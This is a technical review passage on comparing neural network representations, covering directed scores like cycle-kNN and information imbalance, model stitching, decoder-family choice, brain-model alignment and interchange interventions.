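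The average also covers only 20 tokens of sentences that are 40 to 80 tokens long. At the start of the network, it has no information about the other words. By the late layers, the network has moved some of that information into the averaged tokens. A late average can therefore have more Shannon information about the sentence than an early one without violating the data processing inequality.

The problem is even greater with a single token. The last token's vector depends only on that token at the start of the network, but it can depend on the whole passage in later layers. This may be one reason why Cheng and colleagues, who used only the last token, got different results for the middle layers than Acevedo and colleagues, who averaged over 20 tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension predicted the first layer poorly. Acevedo and colleagues found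 that middle layers predicted other layers well, and that other layers predicted them about equally well.

Keeping the activations at every token would separate the two explanations. An early layer would then determine every later one, so any advantage of late layers would have to come from the limits of the decoder. Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of up to 20 tokens in some of their tests on translations, but this still leaves out the start of the sentence.

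### Images and text

Many more studies have tested whether models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, end up with similar representations, but most of them use symmetric scores. Acevedo and colleagues measured both directions on photographs and their captions, joining five captions per photograph into one text. At the best layers, Δ was about 0.10 from DeepSeek-V3 to the image model DinoV2 and about 0.30 in reverse. For another image model, image-gpt-large, the values were 0.40 and 0.60. CLIP, whose image and text networks were trained together to match, was more symmetric.

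Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, looked for such a gap across many more models: 22 for images, 29 for text and 7 for point clouds, which describe the surface of a 3D object as a set of points. They used a score called cycle-kNN. To compute it from X to Y, they found each input's k nearest neighbours in Y, then the k nearest neighbours of each of those in X. The score is the share of inputs that reappear in their own second set of neighbours.

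The arrow is easy to misread because it points opposite to the arrow in information imbalance. The score from vision to language measures whether neighbours in the language model are also close in the vision model. A high score therefore means that language neighbours are a good guide to vision neighbours, which in the notation of information imbalance is prediction from language to vision.

On 1,024 pairs of images and texts from Wikipedia, with k = 10, the average score was 0.577 from vision to language and 0.566 from language to vision. Unrelated representations would score about 0.09. The vision-to-language score was higher for 530 of the 638 pairs of models. The direction of this difference agrees with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V3 predicts image models better than they predict it.

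The gap is consistent but only about one percentage point. The 638 pairs are also far from independent. Each image model appears in 29 of them, and all the pairs use the same 1,024 examples, so a quirk of those examples could push most pairs in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also computed the score for every combination of layers and reported the highest value in each direction, so the two scores for a pair of models may come from different layers.

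Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that models of all kinds converge towards the structure of language. But a gap between finished models doesn't show that their structure is getting closer to that of language. If it got closer as models improved, one might expect the gap to change with model size, but it didn't change across models ranging from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues count this as a sign of robustness and leave changes during training to future work.

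#### Density and noise

Their own tests with artificial data suggest a less interesting explanation, that one representation may just be noisier than the other. They generated pairs of 128-dimensional representations from the same underlying points and added up to five times as much noise to one as to the other. Cycle-kNN showed a gap in favour of the less noisy side, and the gap grew with the difference in noise. The result was the same in eight kinds of artificial data.

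This effect depends on how large the noise is compared with the distances between different inputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to density, saying that language models pack their activations more closely together, which makes their neighbourhoods more coherent. But density itself can't be the cause, because halving all of a representation's distances doubles its density along every direction and leaves every list of neighbours unchanged. In their test, both sides had the same underlying content, but one was noisier.

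In trained networks, "noise" would mean any variation that the other model doesn't share. An image model may respond to lighting, background and camera angle, which a text is unlikely to mention. These are real features of the image, but they act like noise when one uses the image model's neighbours to predict the text model's. Such a gap shows, as expected, that images have more unshared detail than their accompanying texts.

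The choice of texts may matter even more in the comparison with point clouds, where the gap was larger (0.628 against 0.598). Each text gave only the name of the object's category and a brief description of its shape, and the 1,024 objects came from only 34 categories. Objects in the same category would have very similar texts, so any competent language model would group them tightly. Repeating the comparison with longer and more varied descriptions of the same objects could test this.

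### When directed scores disagree

Different directed scores don't always agree about which of two representations contains more, though they should if one really does. Zhang and colleagues also tried a directed version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. It gave the same direction as cycle-kNN between images and text, but the opposite direction between images and point clouds. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in the number of dimensions, which affect the directed CKA score, and partly to the fact that cycle-kNN depends on close neighbours while CKA depends on the overall pattern of variance.

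Linear R² and information imbalance can also disagree. In the earlier example, a layer has 1,000 independent units and a feature equals one of them, so R² is 1 from the layer to the feature and 0.001 in reverse. Information imbalance is close to 1 in both directions, as it would be for unrelated variables, because the feature has almost no effect on which inputs are neighbours in the layer.

Unshared variance in the source worsens the predictions of a nearest-neighbour decoder but not those of a linear decoder, which can ignore it. Acevedo and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared a Gaussian vector with a part of itself. The gap between the two directions was clear with 100 dimensions but small with 100,000. A small gap in information imbalance is therefore weak evidence that two large layers have the same content.

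So far, the evidence about language models comes mostly from nearest-neighbour methods and the evidence about brains from linear regression, so the results can't be compared directly. Running both methods on the same activations would take little compute. Acevedo and colleagues say they plan to check whether linear maps and model stitching show the same asymmetries.

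## Stitching one network into another

Regression and nearest-neighbour scores measure how well one network's activations predict another's. Stitching tests whether the second network can still do its task when the first network's activations replace its own. Like those scores, stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other, though not always for the same reasons.

### The procedure

A researcher trains two networks, the sender and the receiver, for example to classify images, and then freezes their weights. The researcher picks a layer in each network and keeps the sender's layers up to its chosen layer and the receiver's layers after its chosen layer. A small map, called the stitch, converts the sender's activations into a vector of the length that the receiver's remaining layers take as input. An image then passes through the sender's early layers, the stitch and the receiver's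 later layers, which output a class.

The researcher trains only the stitch, usually so that the combined network gives the correct answer on labelled images. The stitch succeeds if the combined network is as accurate on new images as the receiver was on its own.

The stitch is usually affine, so that it can't learn much of the task by itself. In convolutional networks, which have one activation vector for each region of the image, the stitch applies the same affine map to every region. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) restrict the stitch further, letting it only reorder the sender's units and multiply each by a positive number. When they stitched together small image networks trained from different random seeds, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, though a full affine stitch did better.

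### How stitching differs from regression

R² counts all of the target's variance, but a stitch only has to transfer what the receiver's later layers use. In an earlier example, model A had the units s and u, model B had s and v, and R² was 0.909 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. If the later layers of both models use only s, an affine stitch works perfectly in both directions.

A high R² doesn't guarantee a good stitch either. In the example of the bits x₁ and x₂ and their product, R² from A to B was 0.995 when B's product unit had a small scale. But if B outputs the sign of that unit, no affine stitch from A gets more than three of the four possible inputs right.

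Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, saw a similar failure in trained image networks. When they trained stitches to reproduce the receiver's activations by minimizing squared error, the combined networks classified images poorly, even after 30 passes through the training data. Stitches trained on the task itself needed only four passes. The difference is probably because the receiver depends mostly on a few directions, which squared error doesn't identify.

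The receiver's later layers also add computation. If they multiply x₁ by x₂, the stitch only has to deliver the two bits, even though no linear decoder could get the product from A. The decoder in a stitching experiment is therefore the stitch plus the receiver layers after it. This decoder can be very powerful if the stitch enters the receiver early, but it is close to a linear classifier if the stitch enters just before the output.

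Almudévar and Ortega compared affine R² with stitching in image networks. When R² was close to 1, the stitched network nearly always reached more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but it often did when R² was low too. With few exceptions, stitching also worked at least as well for sorting images into 20 broad categories as for sorting them into the 100 narrower categories within those. The narrower sorting requires more information from the sender.

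Stitching and measures of shared variance can lead to different conclusions about the brain. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) used a linear map to feed brain recordings from people and monkeys into VGG-16, an image network. The study fitted the map to the network's activations but judged it by the network's output. Earlier studies based on shared variance had matched early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. In this study, every area worked best when connected to a late layer, even V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

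Sexton and Love conclude that all these areas contain information about the kind of object, even if most of the variance in the early areas reflects simpler features. They suggest that later areas send this information back to the early ones. They tested only one direction, because the reverse would mean replacing activity in a living brain with a network's activations.

### When a perfect stitch exists

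Let Z₁ be the sender's activations, Z₂ the receiver's own activations at the point where the stitch enters, and Y the correct answer. Almudévar and Ortega call Z₁ perfectly stitchable into Z₂ if some stitch lets the receiver predict Y with the same average penalty as it has on Z₂. They assume that the receiver's later layers make the best possible predictions from Z₂, and that the stitch can be any function. Their theorem states that a perfect stitch exists exactly when

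I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Z₂ reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z₁. If it is zero, Z₁ contains all of Z₂'s information about Y.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the conditional information is zero, so Z₂ adds nothing about Y once Z₁ is known. For each value of Z₁, a stitch could pick a value of Z₂ at random, using the probabilities Z₂ has given that value of Z₁. The picked value is then related to Y just as the true one is, so the receiver's penalty is the same. A stitch that always picks the best value for each Z₁ does at least as well.

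The other half needs a further assumption. A perfect stitch shows that Z₁ predicts Y as well as Z₂ does, but the two may carry different information about Y. Let Y be a fair bit, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be bits that each equal Y 90% of the time, with independent errors. Replacing Z₂ with Z₁ leaves the penalty unchanged, and so does the reverse, so stitching is perfect in both directions. But because the errors are independent, Z₂ adds about 0.21 bits to what Z₁ reveals about Y. Almudévar and Ortega overlook this case in their proof. The theorem holds if Z₂ determines Y, which is nearly true of a classifier that is almost always right.

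They also have a version for limited stitches. Here the decoder family V contains the receiver's later layers applied to Z₂, and the same layers applied to the output of any permitted stitch from Z₁. Then

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, lowest stitched penalty − receiver's own penalty)

The left side is the usable information about Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁. If the receiver's own penalty is 0.3 bits and the best stitch gives 0.5 bits, Z₂ adds 0.2 bits. This version doesn't require the receiver to be optimal. It follows almost directly from the choice of V, which lets an observer with both Z₁ and Z₂ use either one but not combine them. Neither of the two 90% clues therefore adds usable information to the other.

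### A layer's input and output

In Almudévar and Ortega's single-layer example, the layer itself is a perfect stitch from its input to its output, but the reverse stitch may fail because the layer can lose information.

With an affine stitch, the reverse can happen. The ReLU layer from earlier turns the bits x₁ and x₂ into h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The network's task is to find the product x₁x₂, which its last step computes as h₁ + h₂ − 1.

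The layer gives the same output for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a receiver had to report x₁, no stitch from this output could make it right more than 75% of the time. For the product, however, the lost information doesn't matter. An affine stitch from the layer's output back to its input can set the first bit to 1 − h₂ and the second to h₁ − 1:

| True input | Layer's output | Stitched input | Product |
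|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 2 | −1, −1 | 1 |

The stitch gets the third input wrong but replaces it with one that has the same product, so the network's answer is always correct.

In the forward direction, the stitch has to replace the non-affine layer. The network's last step is affine, so an affine stitch makes the whole computation affine, and the sign of its output matches the product for at most three of the four inputs.

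More generally, a network's later layers can use only the information that earlier layers pass on. Information that a layer discards therefore can't affect the network's own answers, though it may matter to a different receiver or for a different task.

### Both directions in trained networks

Almudévar and Ortega tested stitching in both directions on 58 trained image networks with 14 architectures, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers. For each direction, they divided the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy, then took the difference between the two ratios. The differences peaked at zero but had heavy tails, so most pairs were roughly symmetric, but a substantial number were far from symmetric.

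They think the peak comes from layers so close together that their activations are nearly the same, and the tails from information loss. But their stitches were at most affine, so some of the asymmetry may come from computation that the stitch couldn't do. The networks were all supervised image classifiers, and the team stitched convolutional networks and simple fully connected networks only to others of the same type. They didn't test transformers.

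Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of layers in the first network into every block of the second. Each layer stitched well into all layers at the same relative depth or earlier, with an accuracy near 90%, close to that of the original networks. Stitching early layers into later ones worked much worse. The researchers had expected a layer to stitch well only into layers at a similar depth. When either network was untrained, accuracy was mostly low, so the stitch wasn't just learning the task itself.

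Late layers can replace early ones even if layers lose information as they go, as the example of the product shows. To sort photographs into ten classes, the receiver only needs the class from the sender, and a late layer has the class in an easily readable form. An early layer has more information, but an affine stitch can't compute what the skipped layers compute.

Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the stitch may produce activations that lead to the right class but are unlike any the receiver normally gets, though their tests were inconclusive. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found strong evidence for this in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained detectors to recognize unusual activations at each layer, and in most cases the detectors almost completely separated the stitched activations from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they stitched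 a layer to itself and started training from a stitch that changed nothing.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked how often a layer's best match within its own network was the layer itself. This held for 64% of layers in convolutional networks and 24% in vision transformers when the stitches were trained on the task, and for all layers when the stitches were fitted to the receiver's activations. They therefore think that a successful stitch trained on the task is poor evidence that two layers are similar, but that a failed one can still show that they differ.

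### Networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different features of an image. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, assigning each of the ten digits its own colour. They trained one network on images with random background colours, where only shape was useful, and another on images labelled by colour, with random digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on images in which the digit and colour matched, so either feature gave the answer.

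| Sender | Receiver | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Shape | Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Colour, trained without digits | Shape | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Shape | Colour, trained without digits | 68.6% | 98.5% |

Stitching worked in both directions, so measuring both doesn't reveal the difference. These results are for an early layer, where a network trained on colour may still pass on the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a colour network into one trained on greyscale digits, using only plain coloured images with no digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task. The stitch had learned to turn each colour into activations that the receiver classifies as the corresponding digit.

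The sender doesn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues made 1,000 clusters of random vectors, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet. Stitching at the third block of layers or later gave at least 96.6% accuracy, compared with the network's own 76.1% on real photographs. Stitching at either of the first two blocks gave less than 5%.

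In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. They conclude that stitching succeeds mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. The stitch only has to send each cluster to the right class, whatever the clusters are based on. They describe the stitch and receiver together as a complex but fixed probe.

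This is consistent with the theorem, because shape and colour each determine the label on images where they match, so each contains all of the other's information about the label. The theorem correctly predicts a perfect stitch both ways, but it doesn't imply that the networks respond to the same cue. Distinguishing the two cues requires images where they don't match.

Smith and colleagues also found that stitching worked better in one direction than the other, though the gap may come from the images used and not from what the two networks represent. A network trained on ordinary photographs stitched well into one trained on photographs with altered textures, which has to rely more on shape. The reverse stitch reached at most 49%, far below the 76% that the receiver reached on ordinary photographs. But each stitch used the images on which its sender had been trained, so the reverse stitch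 used the altered images, which are harder. The receiver alone reached only 7% on them.

### What the stitch learns to match

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare several targets for training the stitch:

| Objective | The stitch learns to match | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | The correct class | The receiver can classify the inputs from the sender's activations |
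| Soft labels | The receiver's own output probabilities | The receiver can give its usual answers, including its mistakes |
| Direct matching | The receiver's activations at the stitch | An affine map can predict the receiver's activations from the sender's |

They add a fourth objective, which also matches the receiver's activations at several later layers. It is stricter than matching only the output, but less strict than direct matching about directions that the later layers ignore.

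Changing the objective didn't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. The sender relied on these pixels so heavily that it did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then used images with the added pixels to stitch it into a receiver trained without them. They scored the result by comparing the stitched network's output probabilities with the receiver's on each image. In the deep layers, agreement was high for every objective, including direct matching.

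### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to train the stitch. For each training photograph, they started from random noise and adjusted it in 200 small steps until the sender's activations at the chosen layer were nearly the same as for the photograph. The receiver's activations for the two images may still be very different.

Suppose the sender detects only colour and the receiver detects only shape. The new image has the colour information the sender uses, but its shapes can be meaningless. The receiver's response to it is then unrelated to the original digit, so a stitch trained to reproduce that response can't learn to link colours to digits. If both networks use the same cues, the receiver responds to the new image much as it did to the original, and the stitch still works on ordinary test images.

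The method needs a target that comes from the receiver, such as soft labels or direct matching. With hard labels, the sender's activations and the correct classes are almost the same as before, so training on the new images should give almost the same stitch. Hard labels are therefore a useful check that the new images are good enough, and the images passed this check in the main experiments on CIFAR-10.

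For the other objectives, agreement with the sender that relied on added pixels quickly fell to chance. Senders more like the receiver did better. The receiver itself did best, followed by a network trained from a different random seed and then one trained mostly without labels.

The new images also made it harder for the stitch to use a cue that neither network had learned. The added pixels were in the images used to train the stitch but not in those used to train either network. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how much the stitch relied on the pixels by swapping them between classes and checking how far agreement dropped. The drop was clear for every objective with standard training but often close to zero with the new images, though soft labels still left some reliance on the pixels in transformers.

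This test may also make networks look too different. The new images start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so two networks could disagree about them and still use the same cues on real images. Agreement was highest between pairs of networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. This suggests that some of the disagreement between ordinary networks comes from peculiarities in how each one responds to unnatural images. In one large transformer, soft labels failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and no independent measure of similarity exists to check the results against.

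The test is also directional, in that it can reveal cues that the receiver uses and the sender ignores, but not the reverse. If the sender detects both shape and colour and the receiver detects only shape, an image that the sender can't distinguish from the original should also have the right shape, so the stitch can succeed. Only stitching the other way, with images that the shape network can't tell apart, would show that this network ignores colour.

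## How powerful the decoder should be

Whether two representations count as the same, or one seems to contain the other, depends on the decoder family V, as the example of two bits and their product showed. The data alone don't determine V, so the researcher has to choose it.

### A larger family never lowers the score

Suppose every decoder in family V is also in family W. Almudévar and Ortega prove that R² under W is at least as high as under V, in both directions. The best decoder in W can't have a larger error than the best decoder in V, and the target's total variance stays the same. They summarize each pair of representations by the lower of its two R² values, so this summary can't fall either when W replaces V.

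This result applies to the best decoder in each family, which a researcher with limited training data may not find. It holds for R² but not for usable information. In the earlier example of predicting X³ from X, usable information was 9 nats (about 13 bits) when the decoders predicted bell curves of fixed width, but only 0.66 bits when the width was fitted. The second family contains the first, but it also predicts X³ better without X, so X adds less.

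Almudévar and Ortega compared three nested families of maps. The smallest has only rotations and reflections, the next adds one overall scaling factor, and the largest has all affine maps. For example, suppose a and b are independent with variance 1, model A has the units a and b, and model B has the units 3a and b.

| Decoder family | R² from A to B | R² from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 0.6 | −1 |
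| The same with one scaling factor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Affine maps | 1 | 1 |

The score is negative because a rotation can't shrink its input, and predicting a as 3a is worse than always guessing the average. This family has no decoder that ignores its input, so it violates optional ignorance.

The two equal scores in the second row are no coincidence. If both models have the same number of units, the best scaled rotation has

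R² = N² / (total variance of X × total variance of Y)

where N is the sum of the singular values of the covariance matrix between X and Y. Swapping X and Y changes nothing, so one-way decodability is impossible with this family.

One-way decodability can therefore appear or disappear as V grows. In the earlier example where A had the units s and u and B had s and v, scaled rotations give an R² of 0.09 in both directions, while affine maps give 0.909 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. In the example of two bits and their product, the gap disappears once the decoder can multiply.

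In trained image networks, Almudévar and Ortega found the expected order of scores for every pair of layers, with affine maps highest and pure rotations lowest. In fully connected networks, the scaled-rotation score closely tracked two standard similarity scores, CKA (R² = 0.94) and representational similarity analysis, or RSA (0.91), which correlates the two models' tables of similarities between inputs. Choosing CKA or RSA therefore in effect means choosing a fairly strict decoder family V.

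### The two extremes

If V contains every function, the decoder is unlimited and all lossless codes of the input count as the same. When two networks each give different inputs different activations, each network's activations determine the other's, so R² is 1 in both directions. This holds even if one network is untrained or just encrypts its input.

At the opposite extreme, V can only pair units one to one and rescale them. Suppose model A has units a and b, and model B has units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. B is A rotated by 45 degrees, so affine R² is 1 in both directions. But no unit of B correlates more strongly than 0.71 with any unit of A, so one-to-one R² is only 0.5.

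One-to-one matching also requires both sides to have the same number of units. Thobani and colleagues note that even the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ between people by a factor of up to two. Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced in 2023, removes this requirement by letting each unit divide its weight among several partners. All units on the same side have the same total weight, and the method uses the division that gives the highest average correlation.

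### Taking the family from a population

A larger family never scores lower, so choosing V by score alone always favours the largest family available. Thobani and colleagues also consider strictness, where one set of maps is stricter than another if it is smaller and contained in it. They start with a population whose members should count as alike, such as the same brain area in different mice, and look for the strictest set of maps that predicts one member from another as accurately as possible. They call this set the inter-animal transform class, a concept from 2021 work by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. A researcher then uses the same class, in both directions, to compare a model with the animals.

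Taken literally, the definition is too strict. The smallest set of maps that aligns five mice contains only the best map for each of the 20 ordered pairs, and none of those maps applies to a sixth mouse or to a model. In practice, Thobani and colleagues choose among a few standard families of maps, so their answer depends on which families they try.

They judge each family partly by how well it tells brain areas, or network layers, apart. For one area in one animal, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

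(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the same area looks alike across animals and different areas look different. Enlarging V tends to lower both a and b, so the score, unlike R², can fall when V becomes too large.

### A simulated population

Their simulated animals were the copies of an image network described earlier, a version of AlexNet. Linear maps between the copies worked better just before each activation function than just after it. Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022) had already found this in networks with ReLU, in *Modelling inter-animal variability*.

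The rotated pair above shows how this can happen. If a and b are standard normal and both models apply ReLU to their units, affine R² drops from 1 to about 0.70 in both directions, because ReLU cuts off the activations along different axes in each model. In the trained copies, the next layer's weights restored most of the linear match. Thobani and colleagues call this repeated loss and recovery of the linear match "zippering".

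Their corrected map is the decoder described earlier, which undoes the activation function, applies a linear map, and then reapplies the activation function. It can undo the function because these networks use softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU that, unlike ReLU, never gives two different inputs the same output.

| Family | Predicting the same layer in another copy | Telling layers apart |
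|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Worst | Worse than linear regression |
| Linear regression | Moderate | Better than soft matching |
| Corrected map | Close to the best achieved | Best of these four |
| Seven-layer network | About as good as the corrected map | Slightly better than linear regression |

Soft matching distinguished layers poorly because it gave low similarity scores even to the same layer in different copies. The seven-layer network gave different layers similarity scores that were too high. Neither the strictest nor the most flexible family of maps worked best, although people often assume that strict maps are better at identifying mechanisms.

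### Mice and people

*Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from six visual areas in 31 mice, with responses to 118 visual stimuli averaged over 50 trials. Each mouse had only about 50 recorded neurons per area, so the team predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled neurons of all the others. These data are thin, because Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues had estimated from simulations that a good measurement of similarity between animals needs at least 500 stimuli and 300 neurons from one small patch of cortex.

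Nobody knows a neuron's exact activation function, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version of the corrected map. It predicted held-out mice best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching, the same order as in the simulation.

For humans, Thobani and colleagues used fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. Linear regression predicted other people's responses best. The corrected map came close, while soft matching and regressions restricted to few units did worse. They suggest that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. If so, the right V depends on the recording method as well as on the population.

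How well a decoder family separates models also depends on the direction of prediction. Soft matching showed larger differences between four image networks than the more flexible maps did when the networks predicted the mouse brain, but smaller differences when the brain predicted the networks. Averaged over both directions, the differences were about equal. *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, an earlier version of this work, reports that soft matching distinguished some models better.

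In the human data, the networks were almost equally good at linearly predicting the brain, but they differed more in how well the brain predicted them. The brain was better at predicting networks trained with a moderate spatial constraint, which makes neighbouring units respond alike. This may reflect a real similarity to the brain. But the constraint could also concentrate a network's variance in fewer directions, which can raise this reverse score by itself, as in the study by Kostousov and colleagues. Thobani and colleagues also had no way to correct for noise in the brain data when they used it to predict the networks.

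Even a family of linear maps that aligns a population well may be too flexible to identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated behaviour from a known network and tested whether that network predicted it best after a linear fit. The network did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. The errors came mainly from how the fit changed the distances between inputs.

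### When affine and one-to-one matching agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of decoder family matters much less for networks that solve hard tasks. Their main theorem is about two networks whose pre-activations match exactly under affine maps at two successive layers.

With ReLU, each unit's activation has a crease, an abrupt change in slope, where its input is zero. The next layer's weights preserve this crease. An affine map can't remove or create a crease, so the two networks must have creases in the same places. Their units must therefore match one to one, up to scale.

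Only units used in solving the task have to match. A ReLU unit is used if its input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its output affects the next layer. If no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than m such units in a layer of d units, then at least m/d of the layer's units match. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is.

The theorem doesn't apply to one-way decodability. It requires affine maps that lose no information, so each network must already be perfectly decodable from the other.

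Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The simulated copies of AlexNet were nearly linear matches for each other before the activation function, yet soft matching did much worse than linear regression. Perhaps the linear match wasn't close enough, or many of the units weren't needed for the task. The copies may also have had different numbers of duplicate units, which the theorem allows but soft matching penalizes. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to measure how closely real networks and brains fit their assumptions.

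In transformers, this result holds for components inside each block but not for the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. Researchers usually record the residual stream when they compare language models, so failing to find a one-to-one match there is weak evidence that the models differ.

### Unrestricted maps and causal claims

Causal experiments still require a choice of V. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces part of a network's internal state with its value from another input, then checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. A variable may be spread over many units, so the researcher first converts the activations into new coordinates with an invertible alignment map, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that lead to the predicted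 output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted alignment maps make this test trivial. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under a few conditions. The most important is that every layer gives different activations for different inputs. The others are that:

- the possible inputs are countable
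- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.

Because the layer identifies the input, the map can act as a lookup table. It can put any value the algorithm computes into the coordinates the researcher swaps, then convert each new combination into activations that happen to produce the required output. The network doesn't need to compute the algorithm's variables for this to work.

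Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of map: the original units, rotations and reflections, and invertible neural networks. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which made it look as though the algorithm's variables were no longer there. With invertible networks, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and with the most complex map it exceeded 80% even when the small network had random weights.

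Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read about one person giving something to another and had to name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned the task. Even so, invertible networks reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

The map needed for high accuracy became simpler as the largest model trained. That model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. So success with a simple map is better evidence about the model than success with a complex one.

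The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can find it from limited data. In the vector task, one proposed algorithm copied the first vector and did the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their invertible networks being too small. The limits of training can therefore restrict V in practice, even when no restriction is stated.

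### Which population for two language models?

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of a map against its accuracy. A population could provide one, but it isn't obvious which population to use for two language models.

Copies of one model trained from different random seeds are the closest equivalent to the simulated animals. They would probably give a strict V, under which models from two companies might not match. A population of all language models of similar ability would need a looser V, under which the same two models might match. The choice of population therefore partly decides whether two models match, which is what the comparison was supposed to test. Also, few developers can afford to train a very large model several times just to compare the results.

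Once V is fixed, a population can also serve as a yardstick for the score. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should differ from brains no more than brains differ from one another. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the model-to-brain and brain-to-brain distances, and the model-to-brain distances aren't systematically larger. This is too easy to pass with a small population, since three training runs give only three pairs. Feather and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance but recommend the strictest suitable class of maps.

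This yardstick would help interpret the scores from the first section, where LLaMA's activations predicted Gemma's with an R² of 0.70. If two training runs of Gemma predicted each other with an R² of 0.95, then 0.70 would suggest a real difference between LLaMA and Gemma. If they reached only 0.72, LLaMA would predict Gemma almost as well as a second training run of Gemma does.

With language models, researchers may not need the corrected map, because they can record a unit's input before the activation function, which is hard to do in a neuron.

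### One family for both directions

If a researcher used a deep network to predict B from A and a linear map to predict A from B, the difference in accuracy might come entirely from the decoders. Thobani and colleagues avoid this by using the same class of maps in both directions for every pair. Even then, the best map from A to B need not be the inverse of the best map from B to A. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, similarly distinguishes measuring both directions from requiring a symmetric score, because the maps between two brains aren't symmetric either.

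However, using the same decoder family in both directions doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the earlier example where A had the unit X and B had X³, linear maps give an R² of 0.6 in both directions. If V contains all polynomials up to degree three, R² is 1 from A to B but only 0.65 from B to A, because V contains the cube but not the cube root. The larger family therefore produces a one-way result even though each unit determines the other.

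One remedy is to require V to contain the inverse of every invertible map in it. Affine maps meet this condition, and so do the corrected maps if both networks use the same invertible activation function. Polynomial-time maps fail it if one-way permutations exist. The condition doesn't remove every gap, because some maps have no inverse, such as the linear decoder that drops the product of two bits.

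## Whether the same variable must be decodable both ways

Once a researcher has chosen V, the decoders in V may still recover model B's layer from model A's but not A's from B's. One could argue that the two layers then can't hold the same variable. If A's variable is the same as B's, then B's must be the same as A's. Decodability can hold in only one direction, so being the same variable can't mean being decodable in one direction.

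### What the symmetry argument establishes

The argument rules out one definition of sameness but doesn't show which definition should replace it, because mutual decodability is only one of many symmetric relations. Others include "at least one of the two is decodable from the other" and "the two have a feature in common".

Sameness must also be transitive. If A's variable is the same as B's, and B's is the same as C's, then A's is the same as C's. Neither of those relations is transitive. Suppose s and t are independent features, and model A has s, model B has both, and model C has t. Under either relation, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C because s and t are independent.

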